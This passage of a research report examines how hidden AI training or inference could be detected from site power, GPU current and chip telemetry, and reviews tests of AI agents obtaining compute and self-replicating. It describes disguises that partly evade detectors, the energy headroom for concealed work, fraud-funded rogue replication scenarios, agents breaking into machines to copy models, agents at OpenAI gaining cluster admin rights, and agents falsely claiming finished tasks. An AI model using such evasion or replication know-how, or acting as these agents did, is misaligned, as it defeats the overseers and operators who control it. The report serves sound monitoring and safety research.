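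The workload would also be hard to detect from the electricity bill. At an assumed eight cents per kilowatt-hour, 560 kilowatts costs about $1,075 a day, roughly 1% of the cost of renting 1,000 H100s at Nebius's October rate. The bill for a 100-megawatt site would already be about $192,000 a day.

### Why training has a rhythm and inference does not

When many GPUs train one model, each processes its own share of the data and then exchanges results with the others. None can start the next round until the exchange is finished, so they all compute and wait in sync. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, model this as a cycle of about one second. Computing fills 55% to 80% of each cycle, and power drops by about 30% for the rest.

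*Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (2025) measured this pattern on eight H100 nodes training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Their power draw followed a square wave, dropping regularly on all eight nodes at once. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) instead describes the data exchange between nodes as a brief spike in power. The H100 measurements support a drop, but a detector that looks for repetition would work in either case.

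Inference isn't synchronized in this way. A server adds new requests and drops finished ones at every step, so its workload keeps changing, and separate copies of a model don't wait for each other. Suppose the power draw of each of 125 copies varies by about 1 kilowatt around its average. If they all rose and fell together, the total would swing by 125 kilowatts. Because they vary independently, most of the variation cancels, leaving a higher average load with a typical swing of about 11 kilowatts (the square root of 125) and no fixed period.

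Training on the large footprint would cause large power swings. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) puts them at 66.7 megawatts for 100,000 H100s, measured from the grid. Spreading the job over several sites would not remove the rhythm, because the GPUs at every site would still follow the same cycle. Swings of that size can disturb the power system over a wide area, so grid operators have their own reasons to trace them.

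### Finding training with a site's power meter

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether an inspector could find this rhythm with one meter on a data centre's power supply. They had no recordings from a real data centre, so they simulated the power readings. The training part of the simulation follows Ko and Zhu's model, which is based on published measurements. Kimpson, Baker and Graham built the inference part themselves, and it has not been checked against a real site.

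The rhythm drifts because each round of training lasts until its slowest GPU finishes. A test that looks for one fixed frequency detected 98% of perfectly steady runs but only 23% of runs with moderate drift. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy. Their program cuts a five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures the strength of each frequency in every piece. It then looks for a strong frequency that changes only slowly from one piece to the next.

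The program detected at least 96% of unconcealed large training runs, including those with the most drift, with its alarm set to go off in 1% of recordings without such a run. The program needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. Detection fell to 32% with one-second averages. A meter that reports only every few minutes would be useless here, however accurate it was.

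Kimpson and colleagues also simulated operators who knew the detector and tried to defeat it. They tested eight kinds of disguise at 46 settings in all, and the program still caught at least 95% of recordings at 43 of them. A variant they tried later hid best, escaping in up to 73% of five-minute recordings. It did worse over a longer watch, with the threshold set for one false alarm in 1,000 runs:

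| Time observed | Best-concealed runs detected |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 44% |
| 6 hours | 75% |
| 24 hours | 87% |

Most of the remaining 13% would probably have escaped this test however long it ran. But in a trial with a very small language model, the disguise required 93% more computing than open training to reach the same quality, so 1,000 GPUs would have achieved about as much as 518 without it. Nobody has measured this overhead for a large model.

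The results don't cover hidden runs that draw a very small share of a site's power. In the main simulations, the hidden run drew 90% of the power used for AI. The program still found it when that share fell to 20%, the lowest tested. A thousand training GPUs in a 2-megawatt room would be above that level, but on a 100-megawatt site they would be under 1% of the load, far below the tested range. An inspector could improve the odds of detection by metering smaller parts of the building. For example, eight GPUs training in a rack of 32 would draw about a quarter of that rack's GPU power.

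Some real runs may also cycle too slowly for the program to detect. It searches for cycles lasting about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, but *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* reports swings that repeat at intervals from one second to tens of seconds. Kimpson and colleagues note that an inspector could search for slower cycles by analysing longer pieces.

The method works best where nobody is supposed to be training on a large scale. In an AI developer's training cluster, approved runs would set off the alarm every day. Other workloads with a regular cycle can also set it off. Kimpson and colleagues tested related detectors on a non-AI program with a similar cycle and on inference requests that arrived in regular pulses, and the detectors labelled at least 97% of the recordings as training.

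### How much hidden computation a power reading can rule out

Inference could still show up in the total energy a machine uses. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) asked how much extra computation of any kind a GPU could do without its energy use looking suspicious.

The energy used per operation on an Nvidia A100 ranged from about 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the number format but also on the data. Even an inspector who knows what work the owner has declared must therefore accept a range of energy totals as consistent with that work. If the declared work uses energy near the low end of the range, the owner can add hidden work and keep the total within it.

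The hidden work must fit within both the energy that the inspector can't account for and the machine time that the declared work leaves free. The upper limit, as a share of the GPU's full capacity, is the smaller of these two quantities:

energy limit = h × (highest − lowest declared cost) ÷ hidden cost + idle-power uncertainty ÷ (hidden cost × peak speed)

time limit = (1 − h) × speed ratio

Here h is the share of the GPU's capacity that the declared work uses, and energy use is measured per operation. The speed ratio is the ratio of the peak speeds of the number formats used for hidden and declared work.

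Kimpson and colleagues found that declared work in a common 16-bit format used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation. The most efficient hidden work used 0.51 picojoules and could run twice as fast. Idle power was uncertain by 41 watts, and the chip's peak speed was 312 trillion operations a second. The worst case occurs when declared work uses 42% of the GPU's capacity (h = 0.42). Uncertainty about the energy used by declared work could then hide work equal to 0.90 of that capacity, and uncertainty about idle power could hide another 0.26, for a total of 1.16. The GPU's remaining time allows the same amount (0.58 × 2 = 1.16). A power reading could therefore fail to rule out hidden work equal to 116% of everything the GPU can do in the declared format.

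The limit of 1.16 assumes the most favourable value of every quantity at once, so real schedules may not be able to reach it. In a test, Kimpson and colleagues matched the energy use of an honest run while performing hidden work equal to 0.41 of capacity. The true worst case is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

Further checks would reduce the upper limit:

| What the inspector knows or assumes | Upper limit on hidden work |
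|---|---|
| Power draw and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| Also its energy cost, from running it again under the same conditions | 0.34 |
| Also that hidden work costs at least as much as two measured language-model tests | 0.071 |
| Also that the GPU was never cold | 0.059 |

An outside inspector can't yet do the second check reliably, because it requires the chip's clock speed. An honest operator would be better placed, since it can read the clock and rerun its own jobs. But if the 0.059 figure held for a whole cluster, which nobody has tested, eight GPUs' worth of work could go unnoticed in the energy use of about 136 GPUs.

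### Sensors on individual GPUs

A small workload is far easier to find with a sensor on each GPU. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces from 17 open-weight models and 25 non-AI workloads. A classifier (a program that learns to sort examples into categories) distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it was not trained on. The step in which training updates the model's parameters was especially easy to recognize.

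Gargiulo and Kulp then tried four ways of disguising training as inference. They tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It detected three of the disguises at least 99% of the time and the fourth 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. An additional rule raised the fourth's detection rate to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

Chip telemetry needs no new hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reported in April that classifiers had identified AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative clouds, but that nobody had systematically tested them against deliberate evasion. Rahman and Tajdari published such a test in June, in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026). They took nine standard readings once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and activity, during 1,404 runs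 on nine types of Nvidia GPU.

Their classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. It also detected at least 99.6% of disguised training spread over several GPUs, even when its training data included no examples of that disguise. Its weakest results, 43% to 87%, were against single-GPU disguises designed by someone who had studied the classifier's inner workings. Gargiulo and Kulp's results suggest that a fast probe makes some of these disguises harder to sustain, though they tested only one GPU.

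A detector can also be trained on approved work to flag everything else. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on an H200, treating inference and idle time as approved. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows that contained disguised training. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference requests, with a median delay of three seconds.

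This approach could catch inference as well as training if the inference differs from the approved work. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the approved examples, the detector flagged all the prompt reading it was tested on. A GPU that should be idle is the easiest case, since almost any computation would look different from idling. A hidden copy of a model running beside an approved one that does similar work would be harder to detect, and Kimpson did not test that.

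The detector depends on clean examples. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 used to set the alarm threshold, the detector stopped catching the hardest case of hidden training and gave no sign of failure. An operator could accidentally do the same by recording "normal" use after an intruder had arrived.

False alarms are a bigger problem in a cluster than in these experiments. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier mislabels about 3% of non-training windows as training. If eight of 10,000 GPUs were secretly training and the rest were running inference, checking each GPU once would flag the eight and about 306 others. Kimpson's detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of almost entirely idle time. At that rate, 1,000 GPUs would produce about 114 false alarms an hour. Operators could wait for several alarms in a row before acting, but an unusual approved job would keep triggering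 them.

### Dishonest operators and inattentive ones

Most of these studies assume a dishonest operator, so an outside inspector can't trust the operator's software and has to infer what the machines are doing from physical signals. In a rogue deployment inside an honest company, the operator is the victim, and its staff can list the programs on any machine, read the scheduler's records, inspect network traffic and switch a server off.

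An operator looking for hidden workloads needs to know whether anyone approved a program, not whether it is training or inference. For a GPU with no job assigned, one power reading is usually enough, because an H100 drawing 600 watts is doing work the scheduler has no record of. The records NVIDIA built to find idle jobs could also show GPUs that are busy without an assigned job.

An unsanctioned workload inside an approved job is harder to find, because the GPU is supposed to be busy. The operator could compare the job with its past behaviour, which works better for a steady commercial service than for research that changes daily. Even steady work varies, though, and Kimpson found that comparison with examples recorded in about four minutes of one inference run flagged 29% of windows from the same kind of work on other days.

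Honest operators could also lose the ability to trust their own software. Agents at OpenAI gained administrator rights over a Kubernetes cluster, and an intruder with enough control of a machine could falsify its telemetry. Rahman and Tajdari's method needs protected readings for this reason, and a separate power meter or current probe would be valuable even to an honest operator.

None of the detection rates measure whether people review the readings and follow up on warnings. Kimpson's detector raised an alarm within seconds, whereas OpenAI had several warnings before it linked its own agents to the attack on Hugging Face. A company that collects readings every second but reviews them only when a job fails could miss a workload that any of these detectors would have flagged.

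### What each method would catch

The table lists the workload footprints each method could plausibly detect inside an honest operator's cluster. These estimates are large extrapolations, because the experiments used either simulated data or at most eight real GPUs at a time.

| Method | Hidden training | Hidden inference |
|---|---|---|
| Average power of the whole site | Large; medium in a small machine room | Large; medium in a small machine room, less clearly |
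| Rhythm in the site's power | Large; medium in a small machine room; small only with a meter on its rack | None |
| Current probe with a training classifier | Any size, if training is not approved on those GPUs | Identified as inference, but not as unapproved |
| Chip telemetry with a training classifier | Any size, if training is not approved on those GPUs | Identified as inference, but not as unapproved |
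| Current compared with examples of approved work | Any size, if it differs from approved work | Any size on idle GPUs; uncertain beside approved inference |
| Power readings matched to job records | Any size on unassigned GPUs | Any size on unassigned GPUs |

The methods with the best test results detect training, but a rogue deployment mainly runs inference. Matching power readings to job records looks the most promising for detecting a small rogue deployment, although none of these studies tested it.

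A tenant who rents GPUs openly presents a different problem, because the provider expects the GPUs to draw power. Rahman and Tajdari consider a cloud customer who disguises training from an honest provider. That case matters if a law or contract limits training, but a tenant running a downloaded model doesn't need a disguise, because other customers run inference too. If the provider can measure only a rented server's power, it will learn no more than that the customer is using the machine.

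## Tests and assessments of AI agents obtaining computing power

No public record shows AI agents renting or seizing GPUs to run copies of themselves. Whether they could do so is debated and has been studied in controlled tests. These tests have become much more demanding since 2024 but still leave out the hardest part of finding a GPU.

### METR's rogue replication scenario

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024) describes a scenario in which a capable model gets beyond its developer's control because thieves steal its weights, the developer publishes them, or the model copies them out itself. Agents running on that model then earn money and spend it on GPUs for more copies, which earn more money. Eventually the copies are spread over so many places that the authorities can't shut them all down.

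METR found no decisive barrier to any of this. It suggested that agents could earn money through business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier and asks for a payment. Agents that captured 5% of that fraud would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. METR expected agents to get past basic identity checks by using shell companies, or to buy gaming GPUs from shops instead. It thought the agent population might reach the equivalent of thousands or even millions of human workers.

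The argument that such a population would be hard to shut down depends on its being scattered. The GPUs in a server with eight H100s draw 5.6 kilowatts at full load, so a small cluster could run in an ordinary office building. If every cluster has its own accounts and money, investigators who find one learn little about the others. Police have had the same trouble with hacker networks.

This works better for hardware that the agents own than for hardware they rent. A provider can switch off a rented server as soon as it learns who the tenant is. No provider can switch off servers that the agents own, but people have to take delivery of them, install them and replace broken parts, and any of those people could go to the police.

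METR nevertheless gave the scenario lower priority than others. Critics who rank it low argue that rogue agents would have to keep hiding while developers with far more computing power built better models. Companies would meanwhile be deliberately running millions of copies of equally capable models, some with access to sensitive systems, and critics argue that a model with harmful aims could do more damage from inside one of those deployments. Some add that replication entered safety testing as a convenient measure of how independently a model can work, and that people later mistook this measure for a prediction.

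AI companies have also given autonomous replication lower priority, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's safety policy once treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards. A 2024 revision reduced it to a checkpoint, and the 2026 version removed it from that set of thresholds. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer holds up a release.

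### The scenario at 2026 prices

The escape step has become easier in one way, since anyone can download an open model with more than a trillion parameters. Running a developer's unreleased model would cost an agent much more. Developers don't publish the sizes of their best models, but one with 10 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would fill 10 terabytes. With some room for working memory, one copy would need about 20 servers of eight H100s each. Those 160 GPUs would cost $720 an hour at Nebius's October rate of $4.50 per GPU-hour.

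Those 20 servers wouldn't need an expensive network. Each would hold a slice of the model and pass its results to the next, at roughly 32 kilobytes per token for a model of this size. An ordinary data-centre link of one gigabyte a second could carry about 30,000 tokens a second. At half that rate, if the model used a quarter of its parameters for each token, each server would reach almost a quarter of its theoretical peak. Every token would pass through all 20 servers in turn, so the model would answer slowly, but it could handle many conversations at once.

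Whether a population of AI copies on rented GPUs grows depends on whether it earns more than it pays in rent. Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, supposes that a GPU costs $1 an hour and asks whether an AI could steadily earn that much. If it could earn more, it could pay for copies that do the same, and the population would grow exponentially for a time.

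By autumn 2026, agents would have had to earn more to cover their rent. Eight H200s cost $43.20 an hour at Nebius's October rate. In Nvidia's test, such a node served about four DeepSeek-V4-Pro agents at full speed, so each would have to earn $10.80 an hour. If the node ran 48 agents slowly, each would have to earn only $0.90 an hour. Skilled fraud could plausibly bring in either amount, but nobody has published a measurement of what agents earn on their own. Each agent would also earn less as more agents committed the same frauds.

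METR's income estimate can be turned into GPUs. The table assumes $200 million a year, all of it spent on rent:

| Chip and terms | Price per hour | GPUs the income would rent |
|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract, October 2025 | $1.70 | 13,400 |
| H100, one-year contract, March 2026 | $2.35 | 9,700 |
| H100, on demand, October 2026 | $4.50 | 5,100 |
| H200, on demand, October 2026 | $5.40 | 4,200 |

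The last row would support about 2,100 DeepSeek agents at full speed. An agent can work 168 hours a week, so if each did as much in an hour as a person, 2,100 would match about 8,800 full-time workers. The lower end of METR's range is therefore affordable even at 2026 prices. Matching a million workers would take roughly 476,000 H200s and more than $22 billion a year, far beyond any income METR described. More efficient models would reduce that cost, perhaps by a lot.

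On-demand H100s were sold out in March 2026, so agents that had planned to grow by renting them would have had to wait even if they had the money. Agents could avoid the rental market by using gaming GPUs, but an RTX 5090 has only 32 gigabytes of memory. It would take 28 of them just to hold DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with almost no memory left for conversations. Agents on gaming hardware would have to use smaller models, which probably earn less.

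### AISI's replication tasks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested many of the skills in METR's scenario separately. Its *RepliBench* has 20 families of tasks in four areas: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining money or computing power, setting up copies on new machines, and keeping access to those machines. AISI reports 65 individual tasks in one place and 86 in another. In one task, the agent signs up for an Amazon cloud account, including the email and text-message verification. In another, it has to put a working copy of itself on a new machine, and that copy has to do the same.

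The agents worked in a sandbox, and AISI used simulated cloud providers and payment services where it could. The test included obtaining GPUs from a simulated provider. An agent could succeed by filling in the forms correctly and choosing a machine of the right size, whereas a real provider might refuse a new account's quota request or have no GPUs left.

AISI first reported results for seven models. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on nine when AISI used only the hardest variants. These scores are pass@10, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. This measure is lenient, since an agent that succeeds in 7% of single attempts will succeed at least once in ten about half the time. It suits tasks that an agent can retry freely, but a cloud provider may well block an account after the second suspicious application.

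Every model failed the identity check, which required a selfie and a matching photograph of an invented identity document. AISI expected this result to become outdated quickly because image generators were improving. Some agents claimed to have finished tasks they had never started, or noticed that the environment was simulated and refused to continue, so their scores may understate what the models could do.

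The best-known figures come from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. Both figures cover 11 of the 20 task families. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worst at setting up copies of themselves and keeping access to the machines.

A 60% average is weak evidence that an agent could complete a whole operation. An agent that had to complete four stages in a row, each with a 60% chance of success, would get through all of them 13% of the time. It could retry some stages, but a failed attempt can alert somebody. AISI considered the models unlikely to succeed under real conditions, where they would have to complete the sequence without anyone noticing. Even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate in the real world or would try to,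 according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

AISI had seen no model attempt to replicate spontaneously. Agents have taken computing power without being told to, as ROME did when it mined cryptocurrency, but this is different from copying themselves. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which over half of the tested models attempted to replicate when researchers gave them a Kubernetes cluster and put them under operational pressure.

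### Palisade's self-replication experiment

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, combined several of these stages in one test in May 2026. They told an agent to break into another machine, copy a language model and the software needed to run an agent onto it, and start the copy. The agents had to find the target's weakness and choose how to transfer the files themselves. A run counted as a success if the copied model answered requests.

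| Model in control | Successes, excluding refusals | Successes, all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 47 (0%) | 0 of 50 (0%) |

Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models copied themselves. Claude and GPT run on their developers' servers and had no access to their own weights, so they copied the larger Qwen model. The 81% therefore measures how well Claude Opus 4.6 could set up another developer's model, not whether it could replicate itself. For the open models, the rate without refusals is more useful because anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals away.

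Most models had more trouble getting a copy to run than breaking into the target. Claude Opus 4.5 took full control of the target in all 37 runs where it didn't refuse, but only six of its copies worked. Its successor, Opus 4.6, was no better at breaking in but far better at getting the copy to run. AISI had found a year earlier that models were weak at setting up copies, and at least one developer's models had largely overcome this by 2026.

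Air and colleagues also ran Qwen3.6-27B on a chain of rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They started it once, on the first machine. It broke into the second and put a working copy there, which did the same to the third, and so on to the fourth. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help. This shows that such a chain is possible, but at the model's measured success rate of one in three, a chain of three hops would succeed only about once in 27 tries, if the hops were independent and equally hard.

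The experiment simplified the break-in by giving each target a single, easily exploited weakness and none of the usual defences. Each target also stored its login details where the agent could reach them, which real websites rarely do.

The experiment also did not test whether an agent could find vulnerable GPU servers, the step that matters most for using spare capacity. Air and colleagues supplied every target, made sure it had suitable GPUs, and gave the agent the target's name. They write that finding such servers is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. Lumelsky and Elbaz's estimate of more than 200,000 Ray servers open to the internet suggests that an agent would find some, although nobody knows how many have large GPUs. A target would also need enough free GPU memory. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B takes up about 119 gigabytes, and generative AI services tend to leave little memory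 free, so an agent might have to stop the owner's model first.

Outside experts doubted that a copy could go unnoticed. Jeff Watkins, of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, said in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* that replicating a full language model is nothing like spreading a small computer worm. Other experts in the article expected a transfer of hundreds of gigabytes to stand out on a monitored company network. At one gigabit per second, copying 119 gigabytes takes 16 minutes, and copying DeepSeek-V4-Pro would take two hours.

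Air and colleagues reply that large transfers are routine where people work with AI models. Whether a transfer stands out probably depends on the place. An accounting firm would have reason to investigate a 119-gigabyte transfer, while a GPU cluster may see dozens every day. Some agents downloaded the model from Hugging Face, as a legitimate user would. Air and colleagues also note that each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, while companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion. If the number of copies doubled every hour, one copy would become about 1,000 in ten hours. The copies would run out of suitable machines long before ten days had passed, so the supply of GPUs would limit their growth more than the speed of copying would.

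The hardware for these smaller models is cheap. Air and colleagues estimate that two H100s, enough for the larger Qwen model, cost $5 to $8 an hour, and that the single A100 that runs Qwen3.6-27B costs $1 to $2. Both setups are below even the small footprint, and Qwen3.6-27B could run on a powerful gaming card.

### METR's assessment of four companies

An agent inside an AI company has advantages that Palisade's agents lacked, because the company already has GPUs and the agent may have permission to use some of them. METR examined this case, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI participating, in an assessment covering 16 February to 16 March 2026. It concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust.

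METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains in what sense the deployments would lack robustness. The agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant size from a company that was actively investigating, or kept one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. Both statements assume that the company has begun to look. METR did not say how many GPUs count as "small", so its conclusion can't be matched to one of the three footprints.

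METR acknowledges limits to the exercise. Any of the companies could have withdrawn without the public learning of it, provided it did so before approving the release of its information. Companies could also redact what they had shared, and METR noted the redactions publicly only where it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sometimes omitted unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to the assessment, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies. It still stands by its conclusions. These arrangements could have hidden embarrassing details more easily than they could have reversed the overall finding, but outsiders cannot verify that.

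METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. The break-in at Hugging Face that July led it to examine one company sooner. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying how the agents had coordinated. OpenAI was slow to connect its warnings but could stop the agents once it had. This fits METR's conclusion from the spring, which did not cover how long a company might take to start looking.

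### How much computing power rogue agents could gather

People who take the scenario seriously point out that nobody tracks GPUs closely. Shops sell gaming cards to anyone who pays, and dozens of companies rent out data-centre chips, some of them asking customers few questions. One participant in the debate reported renting three servers, each with eight H100s, the week before without any identity check. If one country tightened its rules, agents could turn to another that wanted the business. On this view, keeping rogue agents away from all GPUs would require controls far stricter than any now in force.

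The opposing view is that legitimate users would outbid and outnumber AI agents. A company that earns $20 from an hour of GPU time can still pay a rent of $10, but an agent that earns $6 can't. If SemiAnalysis is right about how much legitimate customers earn from AI tools, they can bid much higher. Opponents also argue that heavy spending attracts attention, so the agents would be easier to find and shut down as they grew.

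Prices are a weaker defence than this suggests. Where on-demand prices are fixed, an agent doesn't need to outbid other customers, only to request GPUs before they do. Agents that seize a machine or use a stolen account pay no rent. The argument about attention is stronger because it applies whether agents rent computing power or steal it, and it agrees with the market calculations.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to about how much computing power rogue agents would obtain. Those who think rogue agents would be hard to eliminate don't necessarily expect them to gain a large share of the world's hardware, and at least one has said they are not predicting that the agents would reach 5%. By Epoch AI's count, 5% of the computing power in operation at the end of 2025 would be about 800,000 H100-equivalents. At October 2026 prices, $200 million a year would rent 5,100 H100s, or about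 0.03% of the end-2025 total.

The main dispute is whether a population of that size would matter. Several thousand GPUs could support a lot of fraud and hacking, and the agents might be difficult to remove completely. But they would have far less computing power than developers with hundreds of thousands of GPUs, who could use better models to defend against them. Palisade's results make a small population of this kind more plausible than it was in 2024, since open models can now copy themselves onto machines that somebody else provides. The results offer no evidence that agents could find, pay for or keep thousands of such machines.
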